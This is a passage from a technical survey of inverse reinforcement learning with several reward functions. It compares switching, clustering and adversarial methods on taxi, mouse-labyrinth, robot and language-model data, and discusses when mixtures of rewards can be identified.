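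The real data were GPS recordings of 59 taxis travelling between the same two places in Singapore, on a network of 193 road segments. The probability of switching between rewards could depend on the taxi's speed. One learned reward had a weight of −49 on distance from the destination and 35.7 on Jalan Bukit Merah, the road on the shortest route. The other had its highest weight, 30.5, on Depot Road. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the first as an intention to drive straight to the destination and the second as an intention to make a detour. Drivers with the direct reward rarely switched at any speed, while those with the detour reward tended to keep it when moving slowly and drop it when moving fast. EM-MLIRL found two versions of the direct reward and no detour reward. When the researchers tried three rewards in the switching model, two were similar, so they settled on two.

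The switching model also had the higher likelihood, but the researchers scored it on all 59 trips, including those used for fitting. A model that contains EM-MLIRL as a special case should fit the training data at least as well as EM-MLIRL does. The names of the intentions are also uncertain. In the trip the paper illustrates, the label changes to "direct" just as the taxi turns towards Depot Road, and remains "direct" for the whole detour.

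### What can cause a switch

#### Subgoals without an order

*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) describes an earlier model that assigns each recorded step to a subgoal, with no explicit switching. Each subgoal is a single state that has a positive reward while all other states have none. The assignments follow the same rule that Choi and Kim use for whole demonstrations, so a step is more likely to be assigned to a subgoal that already has many steps, but it can always be assigned to a new one.

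These simple rewards greatly reduce the planning needed. Michini and How consider only states that the demonstrator visited as possible subgoals, so they can solve one planning problem for each of those states in advance. The sampler then looks up the action values. The model can also explain a round trip, in which a walker passes the same square in both directions. A fixed reward on positions would usually favour one direction at that square, but two subgoals can account for both.

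The order of the steps doesn't matter, so neighbouring steps don't help to identify each other's subgoals. If the left-preferring and right-preferring rewards had equal shares, every left action would have a weight of 0.9 on the left-preferring reward, whatever came before or after it. Ignoring order also weakens the evidence that there are several goals. Once the shares ρₖ are fixed, the probability of an action is Σₖ ρₖπₖ(a|s), which depends only on the current state. This mixture is therefore an ordinary policy, which a single unrestricted reward function could reproduce exactly. Only the requirement that each reward be so simple separates the subgoals.

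#### Gradual drift

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume that an animal's motives change gradually, as it tires or drinks its fill. Their method, DIRL, uses K "goal maps", each of which gives every state a reward, and mixes them in proportions that change over time:

rₜ(s) = α₁,ₜu₁(s) + α₂,ₜu₂(s) + …

Here uₖ(s) is the reward of state s in map k, and αₖ,ₜ is the map's weight at step t. Each weight equals its previous value plus a small random amount with variance σ². A separate reward for each of 127 states at each of 20 steps would require 2,540 numbers, but two maps and their weights require only 294.

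All the demonstrations share the same weights at step t, so the animals have to be doing roughly the same thing at the same time. Ashwood and colleagues therefore group similar paths before fitting. Sharing weights can also make sudden changes look gradual. If half the mice turn for home at step 5 and the other half at step 10, the shared weights have to change between those steps, even though each mouse's preference changed all at once.

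#### A Markov chain

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, also model sudden switches. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), replaces τ(j,s,k) with a state-independent table, so the next intention depends only on the current one. When the transition probabilities are known, HIQL refits each reward with inverse action-value iteration.

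In a chain of this kind, the probability of switching intentions doesn't depend on how long the current one has lasted. If the probability of keeping an intention at each step is 0.9, an intention lasts ten steps on average, but the chance of a switch at the next step is 10% whether it has lasted one step or fifty. This makes the chain a poor model of thirst, which builds over time.

Zhu and colleagues compared HIQL with DIRL in a 5 × 5 grid where a demonstrator heading for a goal could give up at a barrier and return to the start. HIQL predicted behaviour better than DIRL and tracked the timing of the switches more closely. But with a suitable σ, DIRL recovered the main goal better, with an error of 2.97 compared with 5.58 for HIQL, and did poorly only on the "abandon" intention.

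They also applied HIQL to the choices of nine mice at two waterspouts. Only one spout gave water at a time, and the water switched to the other spout once a mouse had learned which one gave it. The state consisted of the mouse's last three choices and their results. With three intentions, the mice chose correctly 86% of the time under the intention labelled "exploitation", and 64% and 56% of the time under the other two. Two and three intentions were both reasonable according to the information criterion BIC, and the researchers chose three because they were easier to interpret biologically.

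#### Place and recent history

Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, let switches depend on the state again, as Nguyen and colleagues did. In their model, SWIRL, each reward can also depend on the last few states. A mouse that has just drunk may want to leave the waterspout, while one arriving from elsewhere wants to reach it. A reward that depends only on the current position would be the same for both mice at any given location.

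The model has four main versions. In their names, S means that switches depend on the state, I means that they don't, and the number is how many recent states the reward depends on. I-1 corresponds to HIQL and S-1 to the model of Nguyen and colleagues. In a simulated grid, the agent earned the water reward for arriving at the water or leaving it, but not for staying there. Only S-2 recovered the rewards accurately. The researchers had built both kinds of dependence into this task, so the result mainly confirms that the simpler versions can't compensate for leaving out one or both.

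Longer histories don't always improve predictions. Ke and colleagues also studied mice wandering in an empty arena, using 159 sequences of 300 short behaviours such as sniffing, grooming and running. S-1 predicted held-out sequences better than S-2. The researchers suspect this is because they had merged repeated behaviours, which made the time between steps uneven. Letting switching depend on the state still helped.

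#### The whole record so far

With 127 states, a reward that depends on the last two has to cover up to 127² = 16,129 combinations, and each further state multiplies the number again. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, avoid this with a recurrent neural network, which reads a demonstration step by step and keeps a running summary of it. At step t, the network gives each intention k a probability qₜ(k). Their method, PRISM, then computes the posterior weight

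wₜ(k) = qₜ(k) πₖ(aₜ|sₜ) / Σⱼ qₜ(j) πⱼ(aₜ|sₜ).

The M-step trains the network to predict these weights and refits each reward with inverse action-value iteration. Given the network's outputs, the labels at different steps are independent, so the E-step needs only K calculations per step and no backward pass. But this means later actions can't correct an earlier label. In the sequence of five lefts and five rights, the backward pass showed that the sixth choice probably wasn't a slip.

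### Thirsty mice in a labyrinth

Researchers have applied four of these methods to the same experiment, in which Rosenberg and colleagues let ten thirsty mice roam a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth had 127 nodes, and one of its end nodes supplied water at most once every 90 seconds. The mice could return at any time to the entrance, which served as home.

| Method | What the reward depends on over time | Data | Aims found |
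|---|---|---|---|
| DIRL (Ashwood and colleagues) | Gradually changing weights | 200 similar short paths | Water, home |
| HIQL (Zhu and colleagues) | The previous intention | 200 short paths | Water ("thirsty"), home ("tired") |
| SWIRL (Ke and colleagues) | The previous intention, place and recent history | 238 segments of 500 steps | Water, home, exploring |
| PRISM (Sheng and colleagues) | The whole record so far | 238 segments of 500 steps | Water, home, exploring |

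DIRL's weight on water was high at the start of a path and then fell, and after about six seconds home became the more rewarding place. HIQL showed a similar order, with mice more likely to switch from "thirsty" to "tired" than back. In both cases the paths were short and the researchers had selected them for similarity, which may be why neither method revealed a separate aim of exploring. DIRL did reveal an exploring aim in a second group of mice, which had free access to water outside the labyrinth experiment.

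The long segments required no such selection. In SWIRL's results, the reward for being at the waterspout in exploring mode depended on where the mouse had been. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward was 0.7 for arriving from elsewhere, 0.4 for staying and 1.0 for leaving. This makes sense when the next drink is up to 90 seconds away. Under S-2, water segments usually ended with a visit to the spout and home segments with a visit to the entrance. The simpler versions switched back and forth rapidly and included water segments in which the mouse never reached the water.

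PRISM recovered the same three aims. Under "water", the most probable actions led from the entrance to the spout. Under "home", they led back to the entrance, and under "exploring", they had no single destination. The agreement between the four methods is encouraging, especially since none of them used labels for the spout or the entrance. But it is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations, because all four methods used recordings from the same experiment. The labyrinth also had only one source of water and one exit, which makes "water" and "home" easy to find.

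### A demonstrator who loses patience

The mice's true rewards are unknown, so Sheng and colleagues also tested PRISM in a 5 × 5 grid where they knew the rewards. The demonstrator headed for a goal in one corner but could abandon it and return to the opposite corner. A hidden counter c rose by one each time the demonstrator met a barrier, and the probability of switching was 0.15c, up to a maximum of 0.9, so the first barrier gave a 15% chance of a switch and the second 30%. The counter reset to zero after each switch. A Markov chain can't represent this because the chance of a switch depends on how many barriers the demonstrator has already met.

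The researchers generated 1,024 demonstrations. The table gives the mean absolute EVD for each aim, so lower is better.

| Method | Goal | Abandon |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two rewards | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
| HIQL, two rewards | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| Inverse action-value iteration, one reward | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL, one reward | 5.32 ± 0.00 | 6.67 ± 0.00 |

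Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error for both aims, but in their table a single reward recovers the main goal slightly better. The single reward also had a lower loss measured from the starting state, at 1.41 against 1.74 for PRISM. For the abandon aim, the single reward did worse, at 9.20 against 6.02. The single reward probably did better on the main goal because most of the data came from pursuit of that goal. It could use every step to learn about the goal, while PRISM had to divide the steps between two rewards and put some in the wrong group.

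The second reward also helped only modestly. PRISM's error for the abandon aim was 17% lower than the single reward's, but still more than twice PRISM's own error for the goal. The single reward was good enough here for someone who only needs to know the main aim.

### Scores that keep rising with K

Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. They converted the camera images into 2,048 discrete states and the arm's movements into 32 discrete actions. With K = 4, the method divided the recordings into phases they named approaching or departing, grasping, carrying, and idling. The boundaries were sharp and similar across objects and settings.

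The next table gives the average log-likelihood per step on held-out demonstrations.

| K | Labyrinth | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

In the labyrinth, the typical probability PRISM gives to a mouse's recorded action rises from 42% with one reward function to 52% with three and 59% with six. With three reward functions, SWIRL's S-2 version had a log-likelihood of −0.73 per action, or a typical probability of about 48%, so PRISM appears to predict the mice better.

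However, PRISM's network receives the current action as part of its input. In the experiments with discrete states, the input at step t is the pair (sₜ,aₜ), and the output qₜ(k) is the probability of intention k at that same step. If the held-out score is the logarithm of Σₖ qₜ(k)πₖ(aₜ|sₜ), as the training procedure suggests, it doesn't measure how well the method predicts aₜ, because qₜ(k) already depends on aₜ.

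Suppose a demonstrator goes left or right at random, and the model has one reward under which left has probability 0.9 and another under which right has probability 0.9. A network that receives the current action can always pick the matching reward, which gives a score of log 0.9 = −0.11 per step. Without seeing the action, no prediction can average better than log 0.5 = −0.69. The network's "probabilities" for left and right add up to 1.8, so they aren't a probability distribution over actions. Testing on held-out demonstrations doesn't reveal the problem, because the network receives the actions there too.

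More rewards make the problem worse. With four rewards and four actions, each reward could favour a different action in every state, and the score could get close to zero even if the demonstrator had only one aim. The steady gain with K is therefore weak evidence for additional intentions. The robot arm has 32 actions, which leaves much more room for this kind of gain than the labyrinth's four, and its scores show no sign of levelling off. (The paper's general description of the network includes the action as an input, though it also allows an image encoding instead, so the problem is less certain for the robot arm.)

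It is unclear how much PRISM uses the current action. In the labyrinth, the training penalised abrupt changes in the network's output, which makes it harder to choose a new intention for every action, but the robot-arm training had no such penalty. Having the action as an input evidently doesn't guarantee a better score, because when the researchers replaced the recurrent network with a Transformer, the labyrinth score at K = 3 was −0.87, the same as for a single reward.

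This also affects the comparison with SWIRL. Ke and colleagues compute SWIRL's held-out score from the forward pass, which assigns a probability to each action before using that action to update the labels. The gap between SWIRL's −0.73 and PRISM's −0.65 could therefore come from PRISM's extra information and not from a better model of the mice. PRISM's score at K = 1 doesn't have this problem because there is only one intention. SWIRL's improvement on that score, from −0.87 to −0.73, is better evidence that one fixed reward isn't enough, although some of it may come from the memory that S-2 builds into each reward.

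Giving the network the current state but only the earlier actions would fix this. The scores for all possible actions would then add up to 1, and PRISM and SWIRL could be compared fairly. Until somebody runs that test, SWIRL's results are a better guide to the number of aims in the labyrinth. Its held-out score levelled off after four rewards, but Ke and colleagues reported three because the fourth only split exploring into two similar maps. For the robot arm, Sheng and colleagues chose four rewards by looking at the segments. With five or more, the added segments were very short and mostly captured small adjustments of the gripper.

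## Can several reward functions be learned in large or continuous problems?

Sheng and colleagues had to convert a robot arm's camera images and movements into discrete states and actions before they could apply PRISM to it. EM-MLIRL needs a similar conversion because it stores a value for every action in every state. It also needs known transition probabilities, a full round of planning before each gradient step, and hand-chosen features. A simulated walking robot with 17 continuous state variables has far too many states for this approach.

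Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how long planning would take on robots of this kind. They added neural-network rewards to a later version of Michini and How's Bayesian model and put a planner inside its sampling loop. With 30,000 recorded steps, one round of sampling would take about 50 hours and ten rounds nearly three weeks, compared with about two hours for their own method. They also tried replacing the planner with simple controllers that steer towards local subgoals. This version ran quickly, but on four of the five robots its groups had nothing in common with the true ones.

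Neural networks can remove the need for hand-made features, but the other two requirements remain. Bighashdel and colleagues used them with their growing set of rewards, and *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* uses them in EM-MLIRL. The simulated radar's reward included a large penalty whenever interference drowned out the signal, and linear rewards failed to fit it. With neural-network rewards and 1,000 demonstrations of each of three tasks, EM sorted every demonstration correctly. Its EVD was 4.3, compared with 26.2 for a single neural-network reward. But the method still estimates a transition matrix and runs value iteration, so the target's position and speed had to be limited to a finite set of values.

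### Reading rewards from policy gradients

Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, avoid planning by asking which reward would leave the demonstrator with no reason to change. Suppose the demonstrator's policy has adjustable parameters η₁, η₂ and so on, and let μⱼ be its expected discounted total of feature j. With reward weights θ, the policy's value is Σ θⱼμⱼ. If the policy is the best of its kind, no small change in a parameter can raise that value, so

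Σⱼ θⱼ ∂μⱼ/∂ηᵢ = 0 for every parameter ηᵢ.

For example, a driver's policy might have one parameter, how hard to accelerate, and the features might be the distance covered and the clearance from the car ahead. If accelerating slightly harder adds distance at a rate of 3 and removes clearance at a rate of 1, then non-negative weights that add up to 1 must be 0.25 on distance and 0.75 on clearance, since 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0. A driver who put more weight on distance would have accelerated harder.

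The learner finds such weights in three steps:

1. Fit a policy to the recorded actions by maximum likelihood, which only copies the demonstrator.
2. Estimate from the same recordings how each feature total changes with each policy parameter.
3. Find the weights that bring the gradient of the value closest to zero.

Step 2 works because demonstrators vary. If the drives with harder acceleration than usual also covered more distance, the estimated effect on distance is positive. The learner therefore needs no simulator or transition probabilities, and states and actions can be continuous. The estimates from step 2 don't depend on the reward weights, so the learner computes them only once.

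These estimates are noisy, and some people's are noisier than others'. Ramponi and colleagues allow for this by treating the estimated effects as draws from a bell curve around the true ones. If g(θ) is the estimated gradient under weights θ, n the number of demonstrations and S(θ)/n the covariance of g(θ), the fit of the weights is

log p(D|θ) = constant − (n/2) g(θ)ᵀ S(θ)⁻¹ g(θ).

With one policy parameter, the likelihood depends on how many standard errors separate the gradient from zero. Equal weights on distance and clearance would give the driver a gradient of 1. If its standard error is 0.5, the likelihood of equal weights is only 14% of the maximum. If the standard error is 2, the likelihood is 88% of the maximum, so the recordings hardly distinguish the two candidates.

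To learn several rewards, Ramponi and colleagues replace the probability of the actions in the E-step of EM-MLIRL with this likelihood. The analyst still chooses K, and must also know who produced each demonstration, because the method groups people rather than individual demonstrations. It can't learn separate rewards for the driver who has two errands unless somebody has already separated the drives by errand.

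A zero gradient also doesn't prove that a policy is the best one for a reward, because the gradient can be zero at a local optimum or at the worst policy. And if no policy can change the total of some feature, a reward that puts all its weight on that feature gives a zero gradient for every policy. This is the constant reward again, and requiring the weights to add up to 1 doesn't exclude it.

The main test used a continuous version of the puddle grid. One walker ignored the puddles and three avoided them. Of the three, one always set off upwards, one always set off downwards and one chose between the two at random. The new method sorted the walkers more accurately than EM-MLIRL, which needed discretised actions. It took 1.5 seconds with 100 demonstrations per walker, against 93 seconds for EM-MLIRL. The upward and downward walkers had the same reward function. The method recovered the wrong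 weights from the upward walker's demonstrations alone, but the right ones from both walkers' demonstrations together. This is probably because each policy has its own balance of gains and losses, and fewer reward functions fit both balances than fit one.

Ramponi and colleagues also applied the method to 14 Twitter accounts to study why people repost. With K = 3, one group of four accounts put a weight of 0.78 on a post's popularity. Its members were a bot, a company and two human-resources managers, although the method had no information about account types. This is encouraging, but the group is tiny, and the researchers had to guess which posts each user saw, assuming a 1% chance of seeing each post by an account the user followed. Likmeta et al. (2021), in *Dealing with Multiple Experts and Non-Stationarity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same family of methods to highway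 driving and to the release of water from Lake Como.

### One policy with a hidden code

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy against a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish the policy's actions from the demonstrator's. The policy improves by producing actions that the discriminator misclassifies as the demonstrator's, and stops improving when the two sets of actions look the same. GAIL needs a simulator for training, but no features, transition probabilities or table of values.

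GAIL assumes a single demonstrator. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, give the policy an extra input, a code c, which they draw at random at the start of each run and hold fixed until the end. With three codes, one network π(a|s,c) contains three policies. Nothing so far makes the network use the code, so InfoGAIL rewards it for acting in ways that reveal which code it received. The full objective is

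min over π and Q, max over D, of E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λ₁L − λ₂H(π),

with L = E[log Q(c|s,a)] + H(c).

D is the discriminator's probability that an action came from the policy, and the two expectations are over the policy's actions and the demonstrators' actions. H(π) measures the policy's randomness. Q is a second classifier that predicts the code from a state and action. L is high when Q's predictions are good, and is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and behaviour. *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) uses a very similar objective.

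In the evenly split left-or-right example, a policy that ignores the code and goes left half the time has L = 0. L is 0.37 if the policy goes left 90% of the time under one code and 10% under the other, as the real groups do, and 0.69 if it always goes left under one code and never under the other. All three policies go left half the time overall, so a discriminator that sees one choice at a time can't tell them apart, and the other two terms determine which policy is best. The policy that matches the real groups is never the unique best. If λ₁ is larger than λ₂, the best policy always goes left under one code and never under the other, and if λ₂ is larger, the best policy ignores the code.

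A discriminator whose input includes some history can do better, because it can detect that the demonstrators sometimes deviate from their usual direction. In Li and colleagues' first test, each observation contained the last five positions of a point moving in a plane, and the demonstrations traced three kinds of circle. InfoGAIL, given three codes, reproduced each kind separately, while GAIL produced circles but blended the kinds.

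Li and colleagues describe GAIL as learning a policy without directly estimating the reward. Researchers can derive a reward from the discriminator, but it poorly reflects what the demonstrator wants. Once the policy matches the demonstrations perfectly, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so the reward is constant. A code therefore identifies a way of behaving, and linking it to a goal requires a separate argument.

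InfoGAIL also fixes in advance how often each code occurs, usually making all codes equally common. If 75% of demonstrators always go left and 25% always go right, two equally common codes can match the data only if one of them mixes the two groups. Fu, Tang and colleagues let the policy learn these shares in *Ess-InfoGAIL*. They also label between 0.5% and 2% of the demonstrations to tie each code to a behaviour the analyst recognises. A second, continuous code captures variations in style.

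Fu and colleagues measured the results by normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 when two groupings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. In a task where a robot arm reaches for one of six targets, some targets had up to 100 times as many demonstrations as others. Ess-InfoGAIL scored 0.66 and InfoGAIL 0.30. A method with labels for all the data scored 0.54, perhaps because its labels were as unbalanced as the data, while Ess-InfoGAIL's few labels covered the targets equally. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs some labels for every behaviour and must be given the number of behaviours in advance.

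### Clustering behaviour before fitting rewards

CoMI-IRL, a method by Mone and colleagues, first groups similar demonstrations, then fits a reward function to each group. A neural network turns each demonstration into a list of 32 numbers. Training moves two slightly altered encodings of the same demonstration closer together, along with encodings of short segments of it, and moves encodings of different demonstrations further apart. The program then links each demonstration to its nearest neighbours. If the resulting graph has disconnected parts, those parts are the clusters. Otherwise, an algorithm looks for densely linked communities, and the program keeps the settings whose clusters change least when the settings change slightly.

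The analyst doesn't have to supply K or any labels, and can inspect the clusters before fitting rewards, which makes it easier to see where a failure began. Other settings still influence the number of clusters. The program treats communities smaller than about 2% of the data as noise, so it could miss a rare aim.

The experiments used five simulated robots. Reacher is an arm with six possible targets, and Pusher is an arm that pushes a cylinder to one of six places. Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah each move forwards, move backwards or stay balanced. The researchers trained a policy for each behaviour, recorded 100 demonstrations from it, and ran every method with five random seeds. They gave labels for 1% of the data to Ess-InfoGAIL, which they ran with K set to 3, 6 and 12. The table gives the NMI with the true groups.

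| Robot | True groups | CoMI-IRL | Ess-InfoGAIL, correct K | Ess-InfoGAIL, wrong K | k-means, correct K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53, 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Pusher | 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.74, 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.36, 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58, 0.42 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.62, 0.35 | 0.71 |

CoMI-IRL did at least as well as the other methods on every robot, and Ess-InfoGAIL did much worse when given the wrong K. On Pusher and Hopper, k-means also clustered the raw recordings perfectly when given the right K. The neural encoding helped on Reacher and Walker, where the raw recordings of different behaviours overlap.

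#### Better clusters, similar rewards

Mone and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true ones using the EPIC distance. It ignores differences that can't affect the best policy, such as scale and the r_h terms, and ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1. They fitted rewards to the clusters with GAIL and with adversarial IRL (AIRL), a variant designed to recover a reusable reward. The next table shows results from whichever of the two methods worked better for CoMI-IRL, and uses the same method for k-means.

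| Robot | CoMI-IRL | k-means, correct K | Ess-InfoGAIL, correct K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Hopper | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Walker | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

CoMI-IRL's rewards were significantly closer to the true rewards than Ess-InfoGAIL's on all four robots. They were not significantly closer than those learned from k-means clusters, even on Walker, where the k-means clusters were much worse. Some of the advantage over Ess-InfoGAIL comes from using AIRL. With GAIL instead, CoMI-IRL had a distance of 0.72 on Hopper, about the same as Ess-InfoGAIL, which also builds on GAIL. Even with perfect clusters, a distance of 0.34 remained on Pusher and 0.56 on Hopper.

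#### Twelve groups for six targets

On Reacher, CoMI-IRL found 12 clusters instead of six. A two-jointed arm can reach most points with its elbow bent either way, and the method split each target's demonstrations by the direction of the bend. Splitting six equal groups in half gives an NMI of 0.84, so the score in the table comes from the extra division, not from confusion between targets.

The true reward depended only on the distance from the fingertip to the target. A reward fitted to arms that always bend one way can also penalise bending the other way, which the true reward doesn't. CoMI-IRL's rewards for single clusters had an EPIC distance of 0.71 from the true reward, worse than Ess-InfoGAIL's 0.62 with six codes. When the researchers combined the two rewards for each target by taking the higher value at every point, the distance fell to 0.54. Combining them this way requires knowing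 which clusters share a target.

The split was useful for control because a user could choose which way the elbow bent. CoMI-IRL's policies also earned significantly more task reward on Reacher than Ess-InfoGAIL's, even though its single-cluster rewards were further from the true rewards. The 12 groups may be enough for somebody who wants a robot to repeat what it saw, but they would mislead somebody who wants to know what the demonstrators were trying to do, because there were only six aims.

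### What clustering first can cost

Ramponi and colleagues point out that several policies can be optimal for the same reward, so grouping people by behaviour differs from grouping them by intention. One of their two puddle-avoiding walkers set off upwards and the other downwards, so a method that compares paths would probably put them in different clusters. Each cluster would then have only one walker's data, from which their method recovered the wrong reward.

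The opposite problem arises when one demonstration fits two rewards, as some paths in the puddle grid did. EM can split such a path between the two rewards, but CoMI-IRL assigns it to one cluster and does not revise that choice when it fits the rewards. *Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Intention, Unlabeled, and Overlapping Demonstrations* treats demonstrations shared between intentions as a separate problem, on which earlier methods for unlabelled data fail.

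Using rewards improved the sorting in the radar experiment, where k-means scored an NMI of 0.57 and EM with maximum-likelihood rewards scored 1.00. The comparison favours EM somewhat, because k-means was given only the radar's actions and not the situations that prompted them. But taking the situation into account is also an advantage of reward models, because the same action can serve different purposes in different situations.

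Extra clusters also add computing time. Mone and colleagues report that CoMI-IRL takes about 30 minutes on Reacher, compared with 41 for Ess-InfoGAIL with six codes, but they include the time to fit only one reward, on the grounds that all of them can be fitted in parallel. Fitting 12 rewards one after another would take about three hours. The number of clusters tends to grow when new behaviour is added. When CoMI-IRL was trained on two behaviours of Walker, Hopper or HalfCheetah and then given the third, it ended with four or five clusters.

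Clustering first therefore works better as a starting point than as a final answer. It removes the need to guess K and avoids the random starts that often left EM-MLIRL stuck. The analyst can then test whether one reward explains two clusters about as well as two rewards do, and merge the clusters if it does. Snoswell and colleagues' method already does part of this, since it starts from k-means clusters but lets EM reassign the demonstrations. Mone and colleagues suggest studying how clusters are related before fitting the rewards, partly to catch splits like the one on Reacher.

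Islam applies a similar order within demonstrations, using a method called THEMES that first divides each recording into stretches of consistent behaviour and then learns policies for them. On one set of student records and three sets of hospital records, THEMES predicted decisions better than methods that don't divide the recordings. The same caution applies, because a doctor can change the treatment when a patient's condition changes while keeping the same aim.

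### Written demonstrations and comparisons

A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. A written example is therefore a demonstration in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Developers usually fine-tune a model to copy such examples. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, apply maximum-likelihood IRL to them instead, and learn one reward function together with the policy. The policy gives response y to prompt x a probability proportional to

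π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ),

where π₀ is the original model and λ sets how closely the new one stays to it. This is a Boltzmann policy over whole responses, tilted towards what the original model would have written.

Work on learning several reward functions for language models has mostly used comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two responses. The usual model sets the probability that a person prefers response y to y′ at 1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))). *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) uses EM to fit several such reward functions to people with different preferences, then trains the language model to do as well as it can for whichever group it serves worst. Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward function generally can't express this aim.

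Results from comparisons don't carry over directly to demonstrations, because a comparison also records the option the person rejected, while a written example shows only what the writer produced. Mixtures are also unusually hard to detect in written examples. Suppose half the writers are always formal and half always casual. Because the state includes everything written so far, a single policy can open formally half the time and casually the other half, then keep the style it opened with. An unrestricted reward on whole responses can reproduce that mixture exactly, so no number of responses would reveal the two groups if there were only one from each writer. Several responses from each writer would reveal them, since each writer's style stays the same. If the responses were labelled by writer, EM-MLIRL's E-step would apply almost unchanged, treating all of one writer's responses as a single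 demonstration.

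## When do separate reward functions mean separate goals?

A model with K reward functions returns K of them whether or not the demonstrators had different goals. To interpret them as separate goals, an analyst needs to establish whether the data determine the mixture, meaning the size of each group and how its members behave, and whether the groups behave differently because they want different things. People with the same goal can behave differently because they differ in skill, style, available options, memory or beliefs.

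### Can another mixture fit equally well?

When each demonstration contains only two left-or-right choices, the true groups, which are evenly split and go left with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, produce the same distribution of data as a mixture in which 60% of demonstrators go left with probability 0.827 and 40% with probability 0.010. With β = 1, the true groups have opposite preferences of equal strength, 2.2. In the other mixture, the larger group prefers left by 1.6 and the smaller one prefers right by 4.6. Collecting more two-choice demonstrations won't distinguish the two mixtures.

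A third choice separates the two mixtures.

| Lefts in three choices | True mixture (50/50) | Rival mixture (60/40) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.365 | 0.339 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.213 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.057 |
| 0 | 0.365 | 0.391 |

The rival mixture predicts nearly four times as many demonstrations with two lefts as with one, while the true mixture predicts equal numbers. A typical set of 100 three-choice demonstrations is about 300 times as likely under the true mixture as under the rival. Ruling out rivals closer to the truth, such as one with a 51/49 split, would take far more data.

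Two choices per demonstration aren't enough to identify the groups because there are more unknowns than equations. A mixture of K groups has K probabilities of going left and K − 1 free shares, for a total of 2K − 1 unknowns. If each demonstrator's probability stays the same and no choice affects later ones, only the number of lefts matters. With T choices, that number has T + 1 possible values whose probabilities add up to 1, which gives T equations. Identifying K groups therefore takes at least 2K − 1 choices per demonstration, and that many is enough if the groups have different probabilities of going left.

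If the probabilities can change from one choice to the next, there are more unknowns, but the position of each left choice also gives information. In *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2006) explain Hall and Zhou's count for two groups, in which T choices give 2ᵀ − 1 equations for 2T + 1 unknowns. Two choices give three equations for five unknowns, while three choices give seven equations for seven unknowns, and Hall and Zhou prove that three choices are enough.

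#### What more states add

Real demonstrations usually pass through several states, which makes it much easier to tell groups apart. *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) gives conditions under which three time steps can identify many groups. All groups must face the same transition probabilities, there must be at least as many states as groups, and the groups' choice probabilities must vary differently enough from state to state. The last condition would fail if, for example, a third group's probabilities always lay halfway between those of the other two. If everybody faced the same choice repeatedly, identifying 20 groups would require 39 choices from each person.

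The extra power comes from the number of possible sequences. With d states and T steps, the number of equations grows roughly as dᵀ, so ten states and three steps give on the order of a thousand. But the simplest version of the result assumes any state can follow any other in a single step. A walker in a grid can only reach neighbouring squares, so this version doesn't directly cover most grid experiments on several reward functions. If the previous action also affects the next choice, Kasahara and Shimotsu's result needs at least six steps and a process whose rules don't change over time.

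These conditions allow each group any choice probabilities. A reward function with a few weights links the choices in different states, so MLIRL may identify a mixture from less data if its features are right.

#### Guarantees for a finite data set

A mixture can be hard to find even when unlimited data would determine it. *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (Kausik, Tan and Tewari, 2022) gives an algorithm that, with high probability, provably sorts every demonstration into the correct group from a limited number of short demonstrations. For each demonstration, the algorithm estimates how often each next state follows each state and action. A single short demonstration gives a poor estimate, so the algorithm first uses all the demonstrations to find the few directions in which these frequencies differ between groups. It then compares demonstrations only along those directions.

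The guarantee requires a number of demonstrations proportional to K² times the number of states. Their length must be proportional to K^1.5 times the mixing time, which is roughly how many steps it takes for the starting state to stop affecting where the process is. Halving the difference between groups multiplies the required number of demonstrations by 256 and their required length by 64, though Kausik and colleagues call this part of the bound conservative.

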